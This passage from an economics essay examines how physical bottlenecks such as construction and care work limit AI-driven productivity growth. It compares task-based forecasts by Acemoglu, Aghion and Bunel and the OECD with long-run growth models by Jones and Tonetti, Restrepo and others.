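The fixed-proportions example assumed that physical sectors do not improve at all. If their actual productivity instead grows by 1 percent a year, and AI takes ten years to double productivity elsewhere, physical sectors are 10.5 percent more productive at the end of the decade, and each bundle takes 0.3 + 0.4 ÷ 1.105 ≈ 0.66 hours. Output rises by 51 percent instead of 43 percent, and the physical share of spending reaches 55 percent instead of 57 percent. The limit on output, previously fixed at 2.5 times the starting level, is now about 2.8 times after ten years and 4.1 times after fifty.

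Growth of one percent a year in physical sectors is slow by manufacturing standards, but over a decade it adds nearly as much to output as raising the elasticity from zero to one. The true growth rate of these sectors therefore matters as much to a forecaster as the elasticity does.

If the improvement is in quality and the deflators miss it entirely, official statistics will show no productivity growth in the physical sectors. Measured GDP will rise by about 44 percent instead of 51 percent, almost the same as if those sectors had stagnated, even though people will have much better homes and medical care.

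The error also distorts estimates of the elasticity. Economists estimate it by comparing changes in spending shares, which are measured in money, with changes in relative prices, which depend on deflators. In this example, physical services become 1.8 times as expensive relative to everything else, but the statistics show them becoming twice as expensive. Buyers therefore look more willing to switch than they are, and an economist would estimate an elasticity of about 0.14 when the true figure is zero. A model with that elasticity and no physical improvement predicts growth of 44 percent, which would be correct for GDP but not for what people actually got.

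Duernecker and colleagues tested how much such errors could matter in their model. When they assumed that half of the recorded difference in price growth between stagnant and progressive services was unmeasured quality, forecast productivity growth for 2019–2089 rose from 0.78 to 1.05 percent a year, and the slowdown over the period became slightly smaller. They did not estimate how large the error is. For construction, Garcia and Molloy's correction of about half a point a year is smaller than the 1 percent in the example, while the estimates for American health care are larger.

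Errors of this kind do not always affect GDP. Oulton shows that if statisticians understate the output of business services, they also understate the inputs of car makers that buy them, and so overstate car makers' productivity. The two errors cancel out in GDP if statisticians deflate inputs and outputs separately. An error in the deflator for operations, haircuts or new houses directly affects GDP, because no other producer uses up these outputs in the same year and so nothing offsets the error.

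## How do task-based forecasts treat physical work?

A doubling of productivity in 60 percent of the economy is a hypothetical example. To estimate AI's effect realistically, most economists begin with lists of the tasks people do at work. They decide which tasks AI can speed up, calculate how much money that would save, and add up the savings across the economy.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gave the method its best-known form and its best-known answer, a rise in TFP of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, derives the method from Hulten's theorem, applied to tasks instead of sectors. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write it as a product of four terms:

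TFP gain over ten years = E × P × S × L

- E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI.
- P is the share of those tasks on which using AI would pay.
- S is the share of labour cost that AI saves on such a task.
- L is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks. It belongs in the formula because AI saves people's time but not the rent or the equipment.

Aghion and Bunel give Acemoglu's values as 19.9, 23, 27 and 57 percent. Their product is 0.7 percent, close to the published ceiling, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. An extra 0.07 points would be very hard to see in either figure.

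### Ratings made for language models

How a forecast treats physical work depends on its exposure term. Acemoglu and the OECD's economists take theirs from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. A task might be "estimate the cost of materials" or "spread mortar".

Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time an experienced worker needs for a task without making the result worse. They sorted tasks into three groups: those the model could speed up that much by itself, those it could speed up that much only with extra software built around it, and those it could not speed up that much either way. Both people and GPT-4, a language model, rated the tasks. The usual baseline measure counts the first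 group in full and the second at half weight. Another measure, which the OECD's economists call "expanded capabilities", counts both in full.

Almost all the work of a bricklayer or a care assistant falls into the third group. The raters assessed software that handles text, which can't spread mortar, rather than construction machines. A near-zero rating for a physical task is therefore weak evidence about whether robots will be able to do it in ten years.

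The threshold of one half also leaves out small savings on physical jobs. An electrician who photographs a fuse box and asks a chatbot about the wiring rules may save a few minutes on a two-hour job, which is too little to count. Suppose site labour makes up half of a building firm's value added, software saves 3 percent of that labour by preventing mistakes and waiting, and firms producing 40 percent of the sector's output use it. The sector would gain 0.6 percent, nearly as much as Acemoglu expects for the whole economy.

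Researchers mostly agree about which jobs are exposed to AI. *Follow the money* (2024), which measures exposure by what AI start-ups are trying to sell, describes a broad consensus that exposure is highest among skilled white-collar workers and lower for manual, operational and technical tasks. The OECD's economists also found that different exposure estimates are highly correlated across occupations. Researchers who all rate similar software will tend to omit the same things, so the agreement between their estimates is limited evidence that they are right.

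A newer OECD measure, which gives physical work its own scale, compares current AI capabilities with what each occupation requires. The OECD found that language software matters most for some occupations, while robots and the vision systems that guide them matter most for others. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the gap between what AI can do and what the job requires is smallest for office and administrative support. Production work and food preparation come next, with smaller gaps than most professional jobs. The gap is larger for physical activity that isn't standardised.

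That result separates physical work that is close to what machines can already do, such as filling trays on a production line, from work that is not, such as plumbing under a customer's kitchen floor. A forecaster who rates both jobs near zero will probably be wrong about the production line first.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and a system has no objective measure of the outcome to learn from. Allowing for smaller savings on such tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

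This discount applies to sectors where output is hard to measure. If nobody records whether a lonely patient felt better after a home visit, a developer has nothing to train a system on, a manager can't tell whether the system helped, and a statistician can't count the improvement. Teaching and social work have the same problem. In these sectors, the tasks AI is slowest to learn are often the ones where improvements wouldn't show up in GDP.

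Construction is different because its measurement problem lies in the finished building, not in the separate tasks. A plumber knows within minutes whether a joint leaks, and an inspector can check whether a wall is straight. Most site tasks have a clear test of success, so they should be easier for a robot to learn than the statistics might suggest. Acemoglu's discount hardly affects them anyway, because it applies to exposed tasks, and most site work isn't counted as exposed.

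### The same formula, ten times the gain

Aghion and Bunel put different values into the same four terms.

| Term | Acemoglu (%) | Aghion and Bunel, central (%) | Aghion and Bunel, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9 | 60 | 18.5–68 |
| Share on which AI would pay | 23 | 50 | 23–80 |
| Labour cost saved | 27 | 40 | 27–40 |
| Labour's share of cost | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.7–12.4 |

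Their central estimate is 0.68 points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. On a log scale, where the effects of the terms add up, exposure explains about half of the gap between their central estimate and Acemoglu's, profitability a third, and the cost saving the rest.

The 60 percent exposure figure comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors, and they don't divide the gain between sectors. Applied to every industry, their result would imply a 6.8 percent gain for builders, the same as for banks. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues point to a much smaller gain for builders, so the 60 percent figure is least believable for physical work.

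The profitability term has a similar weakness. It comes from a computer vision study by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that at current costs US firms would find AI worthwhile for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel reason that this share will rise to about 50 percent in ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. That reasoning suits software, but computing is only one of the costs of a bricklaying machine, and there is no reason to expect the cost of motors, steel, haulage and technicians to fall by 22 percent a year.

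Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect without using tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year, compared with 0.8 if it matches the effect of computers in the United States after 1995. Choosing between these comparisons partly means judging how much AI will change physical work, since electric motors changed how people on factory floors handled things, while builders got very little out of computers.

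Other forecasts vary widely too. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, according to a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). The yearly contribution peaks at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, applied the same kind of accounting to records of what people ask Claude to do and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, as the blog *AI Economics* (2026) reports. Usage records are better evidence of what people do with AI than a rater's guess, but they also leave out physical work, such as carrying plasterboard upstairs, because people don't ask a chatbot to do it.

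### Where the 30 percent comes from

The OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief assume that AI raises productivity by 30 percent on the tasks it can help with. They base this on seven experiments and quasi-experiments, which they present in their *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*. Three concern programming, and the others cover customer service, professional writing, business consulting, and a mix of writing emails and understanding texts. The average gain is 37 percent, or 31 percent without the programming studies.

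Filippucci and colleagues regard a 30 percent gain as cautious, partly because earlier forecasters treated the percentage of time saved as the percentage gain in output. If AI cuts the time for a task by 40 percent, a worker can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as many tasks in an hour, a gain of 67 percent rather than 40. When Filippucci and colleagues converted every study to output per hour, the average gain rose to 57 percent, or 41 percent excluding programming.

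None of the seven studies involves physical work, so they support the 30 percent figure only for desk work. The nearest evidence from physical production is less encouraging. McElheran, Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to study AI in American factories, and presented their results at the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session. Factories that adopted industrial AI bought more robots and cut jobs, but their productivity and profits fell in the short run. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. Among firms that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster.

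These factories were using AI that predates the current generation of language models, and a factory can reorganise around a machine in ways a building site can't. Still, a forecaster who assumes the same 30 percent gain from robots on building sites as from a chatbot in a call centre is using an estimate from work that has little in common with construction.

### What the OECD's economists expect for builders

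Most forecasters apply one exposure figure to the whole economy. The OECD's economists calculate a gain for each sector instead, which makes their treatment of construction easier to check. Their most recent study, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 US industries and concludes that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to aggregate TFP growth over the next decade. For each sector they multiply three numbers:

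Sector's TFP gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms adopting

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) has no separate term for profitability, since firms presumably adopt AI where it is profitable. It also leaves out the labour share, because someone who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and office space they were using, so the whole saving counts towards TFP. Even with the same assumptions about AI, leaving out Acemoglu's 57 percent labour share raises the result by about three-quarters.

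Eloundou and colleagues rate between 50 and 80 percent of tasks as exposed in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, software and consulting, and about 10 to 30 percent in agriculture, mining and construction. The lower figure in each range uses the baseline ratings, and the higher one assumes that developers build extra software.

The slides for *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) give adoption rates of 23 percent in a slow scenario and 40 percent in a fast one, based on how quickly American firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. For construction the formula then gives:

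- Slow adoption, baseline ratings: 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.23 ≈ 0.7 percent over ten years.
- Fast adoption, expanded ratings: 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 3.6 percent over ten years.

Even the larger gain is under 0.4 points a year. That may still be too high, because it is based on builders adopting AI at the same rate as everyone else, and they were far behind other industries in buying computers. In one scenario, Filippucci and colleagues let knowledge-intensive firms adopt AI faster than others while keeping average adoption at 40 percent. That scenario probably describes construction better.

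*The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) forecasts ten-year gains ranging from 1–2 percent in farming, fishing and mining to 15–20 percent in knowledge-intensive services. Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where firms are slower to adopt AI and more people work in manufacturing and personal services.

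Health care ranks much higher than construction in these ratings, in the upper third of more than forty industries, because doctors, nurses and administrators spend so much time on records, letters and appointments. A forecast of large gains in hospitals is mostly about that paperwork. It implies little about washing, lifting or operating on patients, except that staff may have more time for that work.

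### When an accountant can't become a roofer

Because the gains are so uneven across sectors, cost disease should reduce the total. Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD find that the reduction is small if buyers switch readily enough between sectors' products, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors. It is large when neither is true.

On the second condition, the appendix proves that keeping workers in fast-growing sectors makes cost disease worse in a simple model where labour is the only input. This may seem odd, since cost disease is supposed to happen because workers move into slow-growing sectors. But if workers can't leave, the fast-growing sectors produce more than people want at the old prices. Their prices have to fall further to sell it all, so their share of spending shrinks more than if some workers had left.

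The effect is easy to calculate for the economy in which AI doubles productivity in sectors with 60 percent of spending and leaves the physical sectors unchanged. If nobody can change sector, output is multiplied by:

(0.6 × 2^((σ−1)÷σ) + 0.4)^(σ÷(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups of sectors.

| Elasticity | Rise in output if workers move freely (%) | Rise in output if nobody moves (%) |
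|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 43 |
| 1 | 52 | 52 |

If accountants and other office workers cannot become roofers or nurses, the number of roofs and nursing visits stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between office and physical output is zero, the extra office work is then useless. At an elasticity of 0.27, total output rises by 30 percent, compared with 45 percent if workers can change sectors. The physical sectors take 81 percent of spending instead of 53 percent, because carpenters and others are paid much more for the same work.

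The OECD's own estimates of the loss from cost disease are mostly smaller because its productivity gains are smaller. Suppose productivity rises 17.5 percent over ten years in a quarter of the economy and 2 percent in the rest. Output rises by 5.7 percent if the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is one. If the elasticity is zero, output rises by 5.5 percent when workers move freely but by only 2 percent when nobody moves. When Filippucci and colleagues assumed that AI doubled productivity in the most exposed sectors, with inelastic demand and no movement of workers between sectors, cost disease reduced the aggregate gain by a third.

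Over a decade, some workers should move into physical jobs, though not freely. An electrician's apprenticeship takes years, and few fifty-year-old accountants will start one. But a decade of higher pay for physical work would attract some young people who are choosing a career. The assumption of free movement is therefore too optimistic for the first few years and becomes more reasonable after that.

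### A scenario with robots

In a further scenario, Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD assume that firms combine AI with robots, so that physical tasks are exposed too. They keep the 30 percent gain per task and the 40 percent adoption rate. The aggregate gain is larger than when only desk work improves. There is also no cost-disease penalty, even with inelastic demand and no movement between sectors, because the gains are spread widely enough that no large sector falls behind.

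The scenario shows how much depends on physical work, but it isn't a forecast of robotics. To decide which sectors robots can reach, Filippucci and colleagues counted the occupations in the top third for routine manual work, meaning repeated movements like those on a production line. This fairly describes what factory robots have done so far, but it suits construction badly because much site work is manual without being routine.

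The calculation also leaves out the price of robots. A chatbot subscription costs a firm little compared with a salary, so ignoring its price has little effect on the forecast, but a machine can cost as much as the worker it replaces. Finally, the assumptions limit how far any sector can improve. Even if AI and robots could help with every task in construction, a 30 percent gain and 40 percent adoption would raise its TFP by 12 percent in ten years.

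### A building sector's office and its sites

To illustrate the effect of these choices with round numbers, suppose that $15 of every $100 of construction's value added pays for office tasks such as estimating, scheduling, design and invoicing. Another $50 pays for labour on site, and the remaining $35 goes to equipment, taxes and the owners.

If AI saves 30 percent of the cost of office tasks, and firms with 40 percent of the sector's output adopt it, the gain is:

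0.15 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 1.8 percent of the sector's value added

Construction makes up 4.3 percent of GDP, so a 1.8 percent gain in the sector would add about 0.08 percent to GDP. Spread over ten years, that would raise annual GDP growth by less than 0.01 percentage points. The 1.8 percent lies between the two figures that the OECD's method gives for construction. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, reached a similar view after rating more than 18,000 tasks. According to the trade magazine Construction Briefing, the firm expects generative AI to help construction's few office and managerial staff and to do little for its many manual workers.

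Now suppose that machines become able to do half of the site labour, and that this half costs $25 of every $100. The machines do the work for 30 percent less than people, and firms that produce 40 percent of output use them. Machines would then replace $10 of labour at a cost of $7, saving $3. This would add 3 percent to the sector's TFP and about 0.13 percent to GDP, more than the office software would. The table shows how the gain from machines changes with the assumptions.

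| Assumptions about site machines | Sector's TFP gain (%) | Gain in GDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of site labour, 30% saving, 40% adoption | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| Only a quarter of site labour | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Only a 10% saving | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Only 4% adoption | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Both a 10% saving and 4% adoption | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| A 60% saving and 80% adoption | 12.0 | 0.52 |

Because the terms are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the gain. Reasonable estimates of the share of site labour that machines can do might run from a quarter to nearly all of it, a fourfold range. Estimates of adoption within ten years might run from 4 to 80 percent, a twentyfold range, so the forecast depends most on adoption. The OECD's adoption figure of 40 percent reflects the history of electricity, computers and the internet, whereas machines' share of construction costs has stayed at about 10 percent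 since the 1970s. Adoption well below 40 percent looks more likely for site robots, unless they turn out to be much cheaper or easier to move than earlier machines.

The assumptions also depend on one another, which is easy to miss when they are multiplied together. Few builders will change how they work for a 10 percent saving, but if some saved 60 percent, their competitors would have to follow. So low savings tend to go with low adoption, and high savings with high adoption. The last two rows of the table, where both change together, are therefore more realistic than the rows where only one changes, and the estimates in those two rows differ by a factor of more than 100.

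Because the machines are an input, they raise labour productivity much more than TFP. In the first row, machines replace a fifth of site labour, or about 15 percent of all the sector's labour if wages make up nearly all the cost of office tasks. If output stays the same and office and site workers earn the same hourly wage, labour productivity rises by 18 percent while TFP rises by 3 percent. Forecasters who take a small TFP gain to mean that little will change on building sites could miss the replacement of one site worker in five.

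## How far can physical bottlenecks slow growth if AI does most other work?

Forecasts that add up AI's effects on individual tasks usually look ten years ahead and assume AI helps with a modest part of the work. Growth theorists ask what would happen over several decades if AI took over nearly all desk work while physical work changed slowly or not at all. Their answers range from growth of about 2.5 percent a year in 2075 to physical output that doubles every year. The theorists disagree mostly about how much the last few human tasks would hold back the rest, and how soon machines will do those tasks too.

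### Free software in an economy with weak links

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a production function, a formula that turns the output of each task (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) into total output (Y):

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)÷σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)÷σ) + …)^(σ÷(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. The arithmetic is easier at 0.5, where the formula for two tasks becomes Y = 1 ÷ (1÷Y₁ + 1÷Y₂). Suppose a kitchen-fitting firm completes 2 units of design and 2 units of installation, so its output is 1. If AI raises design tenfold, to 20 units, output rises to 1.82. Even with unlimited design, output can't exceed 2, because installation stays at 2 units.

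Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made all the tasks behind a share s of GDP infinitely productive, and the output of every other task stayed the same, Jones and Tonetti's model would multiply GDP by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They also apply the formula to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Their calculation leaves out any extra building or nursing that former office workers might do. If all these workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people and equipment already there, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ). The last column uses that assumption.

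| Elasticity | Free software: rise in GDP (%) | Free cognitive work, nobody changes job (%) | Free cognitive work, everyone moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 11 | 66 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 19 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 238 | 406 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, letting people change jobs raises the gain from 19 to 78 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP again rises by 19 percent. In that calculation, cognitive labour is half of all inputs instead of a third. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent only if the elasticity is about 0.2, so the lower elasticity offsets the effect of the larger share.

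### Dating automation with a chatbot

Jones and Tonetti's model builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In both, automation spreads a given stock of machines over more tasks, leaving fewer machines for each, and concentrates workers on the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. They did not measure how much automation had contributed to past growth.

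To measure it, Jones and Tonetti split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = b + k × m

- b is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources.
- k is capital's share of income.
- m is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year.

Replacing a worker with a machine does not immediately raise TFP in this model, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. TFP rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have improved much.

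Separating b from m requires knowing how fast automation spread. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could have done in 1950, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. In a simple average of its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

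The effective productivity of labour grew by 2.3 percent a year over the period. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks explains 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 2.4 points of that, which leaves b at about −0.1. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so m is about (1.2 + 0.1) ÷ 0.35, or 3.6 points with unrounded inputs. The gap is at least 3.2 points in every industry studied. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened.

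These figures depend heavily on the chatbot's estimates. If automation actually spread at half the estimated rate, the lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. Their estimates also differ between drafts and definitions. The January 2026 draft had a headline gap of 5 points, and a summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

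They studied agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software separately but included construction only as part of private business, so the average doesn't show how unusual it is. If, for illustration, builders had automated 0.5 percent of their remaining manual tasks each year, then with flat productivity and a steady labour share, the same method would put b at about −0.7 percent a year. Something else, possibly tighter regulation, must then have been making building less productive. A forecast based on the average industry would miss this drag.

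### Growth of 2.5 percent, or an explosion by 2060

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop and run the model twice. In this loop, automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research produces better machines that can take over more tasks.

In the first run, machines across the economy keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti tried three long-run assumptions: 3 percent of tasks always need people, human tasks fall towards zero, or machines eventually do everything. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so in this run, whether robots ever master the last few tasks has almost no effect on growth this century.

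In the second run, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the average since 1870, so it doesn't match the actual economy even at the start. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk from May, gives higher figures, including 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fast case.

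Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is how fast people improve at the tasks they still do, and 3 is the growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The private business sector's rate of 1.7 gives 0.98, and a rate of 1.8 would give 1.02. So the chatbot's estimate puts the economy almost exactly at the threshold, but growth near the threshold accelerates so slowly that crossing it would make little difference for a very long time.

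### The work that might stay with people

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands or its price rises without limit, and he calls all other work supplementary. His examples of bottlenecks include sheltering people, producing energy and maintaining infrastructure, so most construction and repair would qualify. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality and crafts.

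Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and A converts computing power into output. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, although total wages end up higher than before. People who can do a bottleneck task earn a premium while AI can't do it, so builders could do very well, but the premium may vanish suddenly when someone develops the software.

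The result holds only if machines can do physical work. Restrepo accounts for this by treating Q as a bundle of computing power and energy that also runs machines. But computing and energy are only part of the cost on a building site. The model also describes where the economy ends up, so it gives little indication of how long construction would remain a bottleneck.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, tend to be hard for machines, while chess and algebra are easy for them. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes far more computing to replace than an hour of office work. If computing power can't grow beyond some maximum, people keep doing an essential physical task when:

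α × L > Q_max

Here α is the computing needed to replace an hour of human work on the task, L is the hours people spend on it, and Q_max is all the computing the economy will ever have. If computing power grows without limit, people are still needed only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of it.

In Bara's numerical example, machines take over office work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Those dates are unreliable because Bara uses 10²² operations a year for the world's AI computing power, but the estimate he cites is for operations per second. Correcting this raises computing power about 32 million times, and machines would then take over physical work after about 6 years. The example also covers the work of only about 500,000 people. With the corrected figure, taking over the physical work of a billion people would take about 44 years,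 assuming that computing power is the only constraint.

Bara's growth result also uses an elasticity of one. If physical work makes up half the economy and people always do all of it, output still grows about half as fast as computing power, or about 10 percent a year in his example. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of 0.3, permanent human tasks eventually pull growth down to the rate at which people improve, 0.5 percent a year. So if robots never learn some physical work, such as bricklaying, long-run growth could depend heavily on how well the rest of the economy can make up for slow progress in that work.

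The need for people to check AI's work could also slow growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that people do to verify it will limit growth. This constraint should be weaker in construction than in personal care, because building work is easier to check.

### Robots that build robots

Economists who expect much faster growth agree that human labour limits output today, because a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to run them. But if robots could do physical work too, they could mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories. Doubling the robots, factories and power stations would then double output, and only land and raw materials would be in fixed supply. If some of the output also paid for research, each doubling could come sooner than the last.

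*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for such growth. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, lets users explore the possibility by linking how computing power improves AI to automation and economic growth. It includes the extra cost of building up capital quickly. Users choose the assumptions, so its results are scenarios more than forecasts.

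In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suppose that a $100,000 robot works five times as many hours as an employee paid $50,000 a year, so it does work worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for upkeep and electricity, it pays for itself in less than six months. If owners reinvested all the returns, the number of robots could double about twice a year. Robots should also become cheaper as factories make more of them. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of cumulative production. On the same curve, robots would cost about 97.5 percent less after a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production.

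MacAskill and Moorhouse expect natural resources to allow many doublings, since people use energy equal to only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They think regulation would delay growth but not stop it, because a country that waived its rules could soon have most of the world's industry.

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) concludes that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year without further breakthroughs. Binder bases this estimate on official input-output tables, which record what every American industry buys from every other.

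Output could also rise before the robots are ready. According to the essay *The industrial explosion*, AI that directs human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive, organisations three times as productive and the manual workforce twice as large. The threefold gain for organisations looks too high for construction. D'Amico and colleagues generously estimated that builders would gain only 60 percent from having firms as large as manufacturers'.

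### Do high prices attract inventors?

Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low elasticity of substitution is fairly good for the past. Most studies find that capital and labour are complements, with elasticities of about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks should be lower still. Computing power has also grown enormously since 2000, while the share of national income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, which is what we would expect if cheap computing can't replace other inputs.

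Over several decades, though, firms can redesign a product so that it no longer needs the bottleneck task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas the high price of a bottleneck should draw inventors to it. Coey adds that AI may make people more productive at bottleneck tasks. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes that each task is done by either a machine or a person.

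Construction suggests that rising prices don't always attract inventors to a bottleneck. Building became much more expensive relative to everything else after 1970, yet construction's share of patents kept falling. The price rise may have attracted few inventors because no available technology suited building sites, or because small firms and local rules made inventions hard to sell. General-purpose robots would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

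The elasticity also stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link, as the blog Bayesian Investor points out in a reply to Jones. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects robots with human-level general skills around 2030, and replies that AI will by about then outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blogger forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

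Jones's main counterexample is the driverless car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its 2005 race for such vehicles. Roads are built to common standards, which makes them more uniform than most renovated buildings. Automating the rewiring of buildings therefore seems likely to take longer than automating driving, unless newer AI systems transfer what they learn between physical tasks much better than earlier ones did.

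### How long does a factory take to build?

The six-month payback depends on a robot working day and night. On a building site that works one shift a day, the same robot would do $50,000 worth of work a year and clear $25,000 after upkeep, so it would take four years to pay for itself. If it also worked at half a person's speed, it would never pay for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to be faster and cheaper than these figures imply, but they accept that returns would fall as more robots came into use.

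Robots are also only part of the capital that has to double. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital is worth 2.5 times a year's output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If machines did all the work and output grew in step with capital, the annual growth rate would be the share of output reinvested divided by 2.5, minus 5 percent.

| Share of output reinvested (%) | Growth a year (%) | Years to double |
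|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 |
| 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 100 | 35 | 2.3 |

Even an economy that consumed nothing would take more than two years to double. If its machines ran twice as many hours and needed half as much capital for the same output, it could double in about 15 months. Binder's figure of one year therefore seems to require very high reinvestment, equipment in near-constant use, or cheaper buildings. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, discusses cheaper buildings, since cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

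Construction directly affects the timing of an industrial explosion, because each new factory has to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that new power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, even without permitting delays, although Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. They suggest that industry could double in about two and a half years if factories can reproduce themselves in two years and devote 75 percent of their capacity to doing so. These estimates assume that construction is as fast as in today's best projects. At its usual pace, construction would be a bottleneck.

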